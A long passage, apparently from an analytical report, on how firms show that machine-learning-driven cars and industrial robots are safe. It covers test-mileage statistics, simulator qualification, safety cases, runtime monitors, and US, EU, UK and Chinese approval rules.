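where *λ* is how often the car meets the scenario, *p_b* the probability that it then behaves dangerously, *p_c* the probability that this leads to a collision and *p_i* the probability that the collision injures someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car faces an oncoming vehicle on a left turn once every 20 miles. A wrong decision to go causes a collision one time in ten, because the other driver usually brakes, and one collision in five injures someone. If the firm accepts one injury from this scenario per 100 million miles, the car can make the wrong decision at most once in 100,000 turns. By the zero-failure formula for test miles, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 turns without a wrong decision. The car would encounter that many turns in about 6 million miles of ordinary driving. If the firm counted injuries instead,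 it would need about 300 million miles without one. The firm can also stage the turns in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates of *λ*, *p_c* and *p_i*. BMW could estimate scenario frequencies from its customers' cars, and carmakers already have crash statistics and crash simulations from designing airbags and crumple zones. A firm with no cars on the road has to buy or collect such data. Without the frequencies, a pass rate is a poor measure of safety, because a car that fails 10 of 1,000 test scenarios may be very safe if those ten almost never happen, or very dangerous if they happen every day.

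ISO 34505 lists frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria for judging test cases (ISO, 2025). An older standard, ISO 34502, helps firms divide tests between simulation, closed tracks and public roads, but it covers only motorway-type roads, which have no unprotected left turns (ISO, 2022).

No list of scenarios is ever complete, and Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that could claim to produce one. For purely mechanical products, one test can cover many cases. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that a car that can brake in time from one speed can do so from every lower speed, so nobody needs to test those. Testers can't assume the same of learned software, because a network that recognises a motorcycle at 60 metres and at 40 may still miss it at 50.

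### Checking the simulator

Simulated turns count as evidence only if the car would behave the same way on a real road. Ludwig, of Applied Intuition, told Latent Space that no simulator matches reality at first. Engineers run the same situation in the simulator and in the real world, adjust the simulator, and repeat until they trust it. Errors can come from something nobody thought to include. Ludwig gave the example of humanoid robots, whose motors overheat. If the simulator has no variable for motor temperature, a robot can learn movements in simulation that make the real machine fail.

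The self-driving developer Waabi tests its simulator by comparing how its software drives in a real situation and in an exact simulated copy. The simulator's "realism score" was 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). An average like this can hide errors in rare cases. If the other 0.3% were turns in which the simulated car behaved differently from the real one, there would be 300 unreliable results in the 100,000 left turns that Waabi searches for a single wrong decision.

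In October 2026 ISO published the first international method for deciding whether a simulator is good enough. ISO/PAS 34506 sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a "virtual test environment". Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that qualification has three levels, covering how the simulator performs, how the firm developed it and how the firm uses it. The third level matters because a simulator that is accurate on dry roads may be useless for snow. An earlier paper, *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, compared virtual results with physical tests at Transport Canada's test track, so a firm that follows this approach still needs a track, instruments and a real vehicle.

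The scheme covers open-loop tests, in which the software receives recorded data and its decisions do not change what comes next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. In a closed-loop test, for example, the simulated oncoming driver may brake if the car edges forward. ISO (2026) does not apply to individual models within the simulator, such as the model of a camera or of the vehicle's motion. It also does not cover evaluation of the driving system, so a firm with a qualified simulator can still have an unsafe car. The document can support an application for type approval under the new UN rules on automated driving, but it does not replace their requirements.

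### Why end-to-end software costs more to simulate

The exclusion of sensor models matters more as developers switch to end-to-end models, which are single networks that turn sensor data into steering and braking commands. Older systems have one part that turns camera and lidar data into a list of nearby road users and another that plans the car's path from that list. Engineers can test the planner with invented lists, which are easy to produce. An end-to-end model has no such list, so the simulator has to produce everything the sensors would have recorded.

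This takes far more data. A list of 50 road users with ten numbers each, updated ten times a second, comes to 5,000 numbers a second. Eight colour cameras with two million pixels each, also updated ten times a second, produce 480 million. Computing costs rise steeply too, though not by the same factor. If each of the 300,000 left turns lasts 20 seconds, they add up to about 70 days of simulated driving, for one scenario and one version of the software. Running them on many computers at once takes less time but doesn't lower the total cost. Ludwig, whose company sells a product for this purpose, said that simulation has to be very fast to be affordable at all. Younis added that beyond some level of realism, testing on the road becomes cheaper.

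Developers create the artificial sensor data in two main ways. They can rebuild a scene from recordings, but such simulators are limited by what the original sensors captured, according to NVIDIA, which offers an alternative. Or they can use a world model, a network that has learned from video and other data to generate new scenes. Waymo uses one to produce both camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road (Waymo, 2026). Wayve, a British developer, built its GAIA-3 model specifically to evaluate end-to-end driving (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*).

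A world model can generate an elephant that looks convincing but reflects laser light incorrectly, and few people have lidar recordings of elephants to compare it with. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Koopman asked in the Axios article. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate such models. Waymo responded with its record over 127 million driverless miles, in which it counted a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. That record is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but it comes from real roads, and a newcomer with the same kind of simulator would not have it. Wayve, which contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, has said it wants the document extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

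### A safety case for one left turn

A firm needs an argument to get from test results, hazard analyses and simulations to a conclusion about safety. In a safety case, it states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each and the argument that connects them. Other branches of engineering rely on this kind of reasoning. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody tests a skyscraper by trying to knock it down. Engineers analyse the forces on it, and other experts check the analysis. The weakness of a safety case is that confidence depends on whether experts find the argument convincing.

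UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies this approach to the whole product and leaves the firm more freedom than ISO 26262 does. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) criticised an early version because it did not define exactly which documents the firm should produce. The freedom suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right tests, but it makes the result depend more on the skill of the people who write and review the safety case.

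Suppose a firm claims that its car's unprotected left turns will injure at most one person per 100 million miles in dry weather on streets with a 50 km/h limit. An invented and much shortened safety case for this claim might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles at least 80 metres away | 50,000 labelled recordings from the firm's test cars | Few of the recordings show motorcycles, or a car emerging from behind a van |
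| It turns only when it has time to finish | 300,000 simulated turns without a wrong decision | The traffic speeds came from another city, and nobody compared simulated glare with real glare |
| Few wrong decisions injure anyone | Crash records of human drivers | If the software accepts shorter gaps than people do, oncoming drivers have less time to brake |
| The car does not attempt the turn in rain | Track tests with sprinklers | The tests used heavy rain, not the first minute of a shower |

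A good reviewer would also look for assumptions that none of the rows covers. Suppose the turn takes five seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so a detection range of 80 metres is enough. At 80 km/h, the oncoming car covers 80 metres in 3.6 seconds and arrives while the turning car is still in its way. The turn is then dangerous even though the first claim is true, because the argument assumed that everyone obeys the speed limit.

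The reviewer would also ask where the data came from. If the firm used the same recordings to train the network, build the simulator and choose the scenarios, a type of vehicle missing from the recordings would be missing from all three, so checks that look independent would share the same gap.

The firm could respond by improving the sensors or limiting what it claims the car can do. For instance, it could send the car round the block on roads where people often speed. Werling and colleagues say that narrowing what the product does usually reduces risk the most, but they warn that human drivers may also crash less in the easier conditions, which sets a stricter target. Either way, the firm needs a reviewer who knows enough to find such problems. In *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, Matthew Graham of Cadence, a chip-design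 software company, says that makers of autonomous machines have to convince an assessor from a body such as TÜV SÜD or UL to get the certifications they need.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

All these methods try to show that the learned software is good enough. Another approach is to limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, carefully verified one stands by. The designers work out the states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety. If the machine is about to leave those states, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

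This approach appeals because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor as a way to satisfy ISO 26262 when the main component is learned.

Jackson and colleagues raise a serious objection. An aircraft's instruments measure its speed and height fairly directly, but a car has to work out where the road is and what is on it from images and laser reflections. If the monitor gets this information from the same neural network as the main controller, it will allow a turn into the path of a motorcycle that the network missed, so engineers would still have to verify the network.

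Giving the monitor its own, simpler perception doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because a monitor needs three properties that conflict. It must be simple enough to verify, prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and avoid braking unnecessarily. For example, if a lidar monitor brakes when 10% of the laser points come from something close, falling snow will trigger it. If it waits for 90%, it will miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would fix this, but would probably be too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking is simple and useful, but it often brakes too late to prevent a crash.

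The researchers' own design, certified control, divides the work between the main software and a monitor. The main software may use any method to decide that the road is clear, but it must then send the monitor a certificate, a selection of original laser measurements that supports the decision. The sensor signs the measurements digitally, so the software can't fabricate them. The monitor only checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance and that the points are close enough together to leave no gap that could hide an obstacle. Because checking a decision is much easier than making one, the monitor can be far simpler than the controller. In their version, the monitor had 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, while the controller had 2,162.

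A test of the monitor used a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The monitor let the car continue when the way was clear. When the controller was altered so that it wrongly ignored thin obstacles, the monitor found gaps in the laser points and did not let the car continue. The results are encouraging, but the test was very small. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, it can miss a tall, thin pole, and it still depends on the lidar working.

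The design also requires main software that can produce evidence for its decisions. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into steering commands and produces no such evidence. A firm that uses one would probably have to build a second perception system to produce the certificates, and pay to test that too.

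## What must a company show before selling a self-driving vehicle?

A firm may or may not have to show anyone its safety evidence, depending on where it wants to operate. Suppose a start-up fits its own sensors and machine-learning software to an ordinary electric car, keeps the steering wheel and pedals, and wants to sell rides with nobody in the driver's seat. The US federal government would require almost nothing in advance. California would require a series of permits, and in the European Union an authority would have to approve the design first.

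### Federal rules in the United States

The car's maker has already declared that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. The start-up must not undo that compliance when it adds its sensors and computers. None of the standards covers how a car drives, so the start-up needs no federal permission for its software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, relies on crash reports and recalls instead.

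Since 2021, NHTSA has required firms to report crashes of their automated vehicles. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), firms reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026. They had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021. The requirement does not cover miles driven, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

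A recall usually corrects a fault only after it has appeared on the road. In October 2021 a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that a diagnostic program could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The driving software had shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered three vehicles, and Pony.ai had already corrected the code. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported a more recent software recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, over how its vehicles handled heavy smoke. The prospect of a recall gives the start-up a reason to test thoroughly, but no federal official would check its tests beforehand.

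Congress has considered requiring a safety case. On 18 May 2026 a House committee released a draft of the BUILD 250 Act, which would require the maker of an automated commercial vehicle to document that it is at least as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver. The document would cover the vehicle's design, operational design domain and testing, and explain how the vehicle recognises the limits of that domain and detects pedestrians and cyclists. The draft adapts the federal rules for trucks and buses, so it probably wouldn't cover the start-up's small car. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson from after July 2026, described the efforts in Congress as apparently stalled.

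NHTSA is also working on its first requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Federal law requires NHTSA's standards to be objective, which is easier to achieve with a braking test that any laboratory can repeat than with a safety case that an expert has to judge. The first standards may therefore cover particular manoeuvres without settling whether the car is safe overall.

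### A car without a steering wheel

Federal law becomes much more demanding if the start-up removes the steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's vehicle, which has neither, can't meet every federal standard because some were written for vehicles with human drivers. The brake standard, for example, was written for brakes with a pedal, and the rules on wipers and defrosters exist to keep a driver's view clear.

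Zoox at first certified for itself that its vehicle met the standards. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it did, as Just Auto reported. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations, which let Zoox carry passengers but not charge them. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards.

Zoox needed a second exemption to charge fares. It applied on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules*. NHTSA asked the company further questions, then published *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) in the Federal Register, inviting public comments until 10 April 2026. The agency granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, a little over 11 months after the application. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July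 2028 without meeting parts of eight standards.

The law offers four grounds for such an exemption. Zoox relied on the ground that full compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA agreed, but attached conditions that it can change through "Operational Authorizations" as the technology develops. Baker Donelson lists several of them:

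- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

Zoox also may not sell the vehicles to the public, and its remote operators must work in the United States, Carrier Management (2026) reported. In the same article, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, was confident that the vehicle's equipment outperformed a compliant car's, but said the agency still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately." His remarks suggest that NHTSA was satisfied with the equipment before it granted the exemption, but left much of the evaluation of the driving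 system to the monitoring afterwards.

Waymo's cars do not need the exemption Zoox received, because they still have steering wheels and pedals (Walford, 2026, *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*). Software does all the driving in both companies' vehicles. Tesla would need an exemption for its Cybercab, according to InsideEVs. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, applied for one for its Origin shuttle but never received it. The longest federal procedure therefore depends on the cabin's design, and a start-up can avoid it by keeping the steering wheel and pedals, even if nobody uses them.

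In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. It also intends to rewrite several other standards so that firms may no longer need exemptions. Without exemptions, the agency would lose its opportunity to attach conditions to them. Unless the new driving standards arrive first, a future company like Zoox could launch with less federal supervision than Zoox has now.

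### California's permits

A start-up needs three permits to carry passengers in driverless cars in California, and a fourth approval to charge them. The first permit covers testing with a driver at the wheel, the second testing without one, and the third deployment, meaning operation outside a testing programme. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set the minimum test distances on public roads.

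| Step | Car | Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver | 10,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Before driverless deployment | another 50,000, driverless | another 10,000, driverless | another 500,000, driverless, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Before a later expansion of the deployment permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California |

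Summaries of the rules disagree about the second row. The California State Assembly's paper implies that 50,000 miles with a driver qualify a car for either of the later permits. The regulation clearly requires a driverless car to complete 50,000 miles under each testing permit, or 100,000 in all. The DMV's own summary, in Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, also applies the figure "at each phase".

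Ten cars averaging 25 mph for ten hours a day would drive 50,000 miles in 20 days. A start-up would probably take longer, because the miles have to cover its whole operational design domain, including any fog or night driving it wants to offer. The fees are small, at $3,600 for the first ten driverless test cars and $3,275 for a deployment application.

The mileage rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures. The start-up must submit its crash reports and records of hard braking and system failures, and the DMV may refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. An applicant could therefore get a permit despite one crash in 50,000 miles if it explained the crash well, or be refused even if it had no crashes.

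To deploy its cars, the start-up must also submit a description of its safety case, covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. It must explain, among other things, how its tests deal with unforeseen dangers, and state the average and longest communication delays between its cars and their remote assistants. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. But the rules set no numerical limit for unreasonable risk, and the start-up must itself certify that it "is satisfied" from its tests that the cars are safe, according to the California DMV. The quality of the check will depend heavily on how thorough the DMV's reviewers are.

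If the start-up already has a driverless testing permit, the rules require another 25,000 test miles with a driver before it can add a new area or type of road, or raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. Software updates don't trigger this requirement, so the start-up could replace its whole driving network without repeating any of the required miles, even though an update can weaken old test evidence as much as a new city can.

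Once the cars are running, the start-up has to report miles driven, system failures and cars getting stuck in traffic, usually every month. These measures replace reports of disengagements. During testing, it must also report each time a car on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. These reports could reveal needless braking, which causes other drivers to hit the car from behind.

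Some requirements concern emergencies rather than ordinary driving. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, and one emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on hold. The new rules require firms to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. A start-up with ten cars needs people on duty for this whenever its cars are on the road, just as a firm with a thousand does.

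Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. It can now also reduce the size of a fleet, limit where and when it operates, bar it from driving in bad weather, or require a driver in the car. A firm can get a restriction lifted by providing data that shows it has fixed the problem. The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The smaller penalties may make the DMV more willing to act, since it no longer has to choose between closing a service and negotiating with its owner.

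Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The firm must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The California State Assembly's paper points out that the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

Even with all three DMV permits, the start-up cannot charge fares until the California Public Utilities Commission approves the service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. Zoox's federal exemption does not replace these state approvals. The company planned to begin charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, but still needed permits from both California agencies to charge in San Francisco.

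### Why a firm might start in Texas

Texas requires much less. Under a 2025 state law, a firm that runs driverless vehicles commercially must get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. The firm certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and come to a safe stop if the automation fails, and it provides a plan for emergency services. The law sets no minimum test distance, but the state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

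The start-up could thus launch in Austin without the 100,000 miles it needs in San Francisco. The contrast has been sharper for trucks, because California had banned automated trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) from its roads. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reported that the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. The new rules let truck developers count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states towards the 500,000 required at each step, provided they supply the reports California would have required.

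### Type approval in Europe

In the European Union, a start-up applies to a national approval authority before putting its cars into service. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what the authority must check in a fully automated vehicle. The start-up describes the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, called the operational design domain, and submits its safety analysis. Assessors examine how the start-up manages safety throughout development, then test the car in selected traffic situations on a track and on public roads. The start-up may use simulation if it can show that the results are credible. After approval, it must monitor the cars and report serious incidents.

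The regulation sets no minimum test mileage like California's 50,000 miles. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through driving alone, the start-up would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. It would have to argue its case mostly from analysis and scenario tests, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept it.

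In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this procedure moves some testing onto public roads after approval. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders may not understand an algorithm: the company may keep it secret, the outsiders may lack the technical skill, or the learned system may be too complex for anyone to follow. He adds that a machine that interacts with people in an open environment is unpredictable. A cyclist, for example, may react to the start-up's car in a way that neither the engineers nor the authority could have discovered in a laboratory.

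According to Eriksson, European regulators limit where a self-driving car may drive, and they test the whole car's behaviour in chosen scenarios instead of examining each component. They also rely on road tests and surveillance after approval, which makes testing a product harder to distinguish from selling it. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about the car's safety, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues as long as the cars are in use.

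The argument fits the statistics of road testing, but it also applies outside Europe, and NHTSA's adjustable conditions for Zoox follow the same logic. Some defects in ordinary cars also appear only after sale, which is why recalls exist. The word "experiment" fits the result best when the authority knows least at the time of approval. The result would be less troubling if the firm released its cars in stages.

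Approval of the car also does not guarantee permission to run a service. Timbro's *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* (Swedish for "Who is driving, really?") complains that Sweden allows self-driving cars only in trials, while Zagreb has become the first European city with its own robotaxi service. Timbro, a free-market think tank that wants looser rules, blames Swedish law rather than the EU, because the law assumes that every car has a driver and lets municipalities block permits. Even with one European approval, the start-up could still have to negotiate country by country.

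### Britain, China and the UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's safety record, because ordinary crash statistics include drunk and reckless driving. The start-up would therefore need more test miles to show statistically that it meets the standard.

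Under the Act, the start-up would need authorisation for the vehicle and would become legally responsible for how it drives. The company operating the service would also need a licence if nobody in the car was in charge of it. The government planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for earlier pilot services.

China relies heavily on permits from individual cities. A start-up typically begins with a safety driver at the wheel, then moves the driver to the passenger seat, and later removes the driver from the car. At each stage it must satisfy the city with its record so far, and it needs separate permission to charge fares. Timbro counts driverless services in about 20 Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. City permits let officials watch a small fleet closely, but they make a developer repeat some of the work when it expands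 to another city.

The new UN rules on automated driving could reduce such repetition. Under them, an authority audits the firm's safety management, assesses its safety case and tests the vehicle, and the firm then monitors the vehicle in use. One version is for countries with type approval, which can recognise each other's decisions. A parallel version is a model for countries with other systems, including the United States. As in the EU, the rules rest on a judgement about the whole body of evidence and set no number of miles that would prove a car safe.

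### Legal miles and statistical miles

California's rules are the easiest to compare with the statistical requirement because they specify mileage. A car's two testing stages add up to 100,000 miles. Showing that the car is no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, about 2,750 times as many.

The required miles are too few to reveal much about ordinary crashes either. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would crash about once every 50,000 miles, and would have a nearly 40% chance of completing the driverless stage without a crash. The stage with a driver is even weaker evidence of driverless safety, because the driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

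California's truck rules come closer. A million miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that a truck crashes no more than about 1.6 times as often as the average human driver. But California does not require the miles to be free of crashes, and a truck on a motorway should crash less often per mile than a car in a city anyway. Meeting the requirement for deaths would take 275 times as many miles.

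The Californian miles help to catch seriously bad systems and make a firm operate on real roads before it takes the driver out. They are less useful as proof of a low death rate, but the low thresholds do not mean that lawmakers misunderstood the statistics. A human learner also gets a licence after a test too short to prove a low death rate. The examiner, however, can rely on long experience of how people who pass go on to drive. Nobody has such experience with a new network, so a short test is much weaker evidence of how it will drive.

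In each of these places, a firm may launch long before it has statistical proof that its car is as safe as a human driver. The 50,000-mile stages are too short to explain a large validation budget on their own, and the start-up could skip them in Texas. The law adds to the budget mainly through engineering analysis, documents, audits and permanent staff.

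## What must a company show before selling an intelligent industrial machine?

Most factory robots and excavators can be sold without outside approval. In the European Union, the maker usually assesses its own machine, declares that it complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. The United States has no general federal approval process for such machines, and its workplace-safety agency, OSHA, mainly regulates the employers who use them. From January 2027, however, the EU will require an outside assessment of some machines that rely on machine learning to protect people.

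Suppose a start-up sells a robot arm that uses a neural network to pick car parts out of a bin. The arm swings 20 kg parts at up to 2 metres per second, and workers enter its cell three times in an eight-hour shift to bring new bins.

The start-up uses a procedure called conformity assessment to show that the arm complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The start-up first carries out a risk assessment, listing the arm's uses and foreseeable misuses, identifying the hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe each injury would be. It must then remove hazards through design where it can, add protection such as fences or sensors where it can't, and warn users about any remaining risk.

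The evidence goes into a technical file, with drawings, test reports and a list of the standards applied. If sensor data controls the arm's safety functions, the file must also describe the system's limitations and how the start-up developed, tested and validated it. Authorities can demand the safety software's source code if they need it to check compliance.

### How reliable must the stop be?

One protective measure is to stop the arm when a person approaches. Under ISO 13849, how reliable such a safety function must be depends on how badly a person could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine the required performance level, from *a* (the least strict) to *e*.

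| Injury | Exposure | Person can avoid harm | Person can hardly avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A blow from the arm could kill. Three short visits a shift count as rare exposure, but at 2 metres per second a worker has little time to step aside, so the stop needs level *d*. It would need level *e* if workers came in every few minutes, and only level *c* if visits stayed rare and the arm always moved slowly enough for people to avoid it.

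Level *d* means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Under a second standard, IEC 62061, engineers score similar factors to get a safety integrity level instead. Level 2 on that scale covers the same range of failure rates as level *d*. With conventional equipment, engineers calculate the failure rate without having to run the machine for a million hours. They use data on each component, the number of redundant channels and the share of faults that the circuit detects by itself.

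ISO 13849 offers no way to calculate a dangerous failure rate from component reliability for a neural network that watches for people, because the network can miss someone even when every component is working. If a person approaches the machine three times in eight hours, the network must miss fewer than one visit in 375,000 to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.1 million visits without a miss. A network that missed one visit in 1,000, which would be very good for a camera in a dusty factory, would have a dangerous failure rate 375 times the limit.

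### A certified layer around the learned controller

Makers usually avoid this problem by keeping protection separate from the network. The network controls how the arm picks up the parts, while a laser scanner and a safety controller, both certified for level *d*, stop the arm when anything comes too close. The monitors proposed for cars follow the same principle, which works better in a factory because a robot arm bolted to the floor is nearly always safe once it stops.

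This protection reduces the arm's output. Suppose the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety standards generally assume, covers 0.8 metres in that time, and the arm covers up to 0.6. An outstretched hand adds 0.85 metres, so the scanner has to react when the person is about 2.25 metres away. If the arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second, it stops almost at once, and 1.1 metres is enough.

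The start-up could therefore let the arm slow down instead of stopping when someone is between those two distances. At the lower speed, each movement would take eight times as long. If people spent a fifth of the shift in that zone, the arm would lose about 17% of its output. The scanner also can't tell a worker from a trolley, so it slows the arm for both. A learned detector could tell them apart and recover some of the lost output, but the start-up would have to prove that the detector works because people's safety would depend on it.

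The certified layer also protects only against dangers that its sensors can measure. It can limit an excavator's speed and reach, and stop it when a person approaches, but it can't detect a gas main under the bucket. Similarly, a robot that works with knives or hot metal can injure someone even when it moves slowly within its permitted area.

### When learned software protects people

The European Union has three routes for conformity assessment. If a machine is not on the regulation's list of higher-risk products, its maker assesses it. Most industrial robots are in this group. For products on one part of the list, including many saws and presses, the maker may do the assessment only if it follows officially recognised standards that cover every relevant requirement. For products on the other part, the maker must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government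 has authorised to assess products. This part includes safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

A notified body can examine the design and issue a certificate, approve and audit the maker's quality system, or check each machine individually. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) records their agreement to assess only the embedded learned system, not the whole machine. Design certificates last at most five years. If the start-up retrains a certified network in a way that could affect safety, it needs further approval. The law therefore adds a cost to such updates, unlike California's mileage rules.

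After sale, a self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, which in practice favours a conventional layer around the learned controller. It must record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. A firm that modifies somebody else's machine can become its legal manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard that requires new protection. A company that fits autonomy kits to existing excavators, as Bedrock does in the United States, would probably become their legal manufacturer in Europe.

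Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and that most networks stop changing before they go on sale. If the rule covers only machines that keep learning after sale, few will need a notified body. Intertek favours a broader reading that could include networks trained entirely before sale, which would bring it business because it sells assessments. The official guide may help, but it was unfinished in April 2026, and the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that it would not be binding.

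If the start-up uses a conventional scanner to stop the arm, it can do its own assessment of the arm under either reading. It would need a notified body only if it used the network to detect people, and perhaps not even then. The law therefore adds to the technical reasons for keeping learned software out of safety functions.

### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of duties on safety functions that rely on machine learning, covering matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. In July 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from their direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

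The start-up must therefore comply with one law, the Machinery Regulation, in two stages. It must meet the existing requirements from January 2027 and others, whose text the Commission has yet to settle, by August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on recognised standards written for the AI Act. On 20 January 2025, the Commission requested machinery standards that cover AI safety features (European Commission, 2025). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August 2026 that none was available yet.

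Gaps in the standards also affect makers of ordinary machines. The European Commission was checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation, and participants at the meeting discussed missing coverage of AI and cybersecurity. A press maker that used to do its own assessment may need a notified body to assess its machine because the standard doesn't yet cover a new requirement.

Industry welcomed the change to the AI Act. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. That is a lobby group's upper figure, and there was perhaps less duplication than it suggests, because the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had already planned for machinery bodies to check the AI Act's requirements themselves, without becoming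 full AI Act bodies.

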